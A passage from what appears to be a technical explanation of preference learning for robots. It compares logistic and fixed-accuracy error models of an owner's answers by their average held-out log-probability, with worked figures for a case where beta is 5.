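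Finally, the engineer can fit several error models and compare the probabilities they give to answers held out from fitting. Counts of correct predictions can't distinguish a fixed-accuracy model from a logistic model with the same weights, because both always predict the same choice and differ only in the probability they give it. For an owner with logistic errors and $\beta = 5$ who answers pairs A to D equally often, the average log-probability per answer is −0.48 under the right model and −0.63 under a fixed accuracy of 0.85. If both models had the true weights, this difference would on average add up to odds of about 20 to 1 in favor of the logistic model after 21 answers, though luck could easily reverse it in a single session. With estimated weights, the comparison would need more answers, so a robot maker would do better to pool sessions from many owners, fitting separate weights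 for each.
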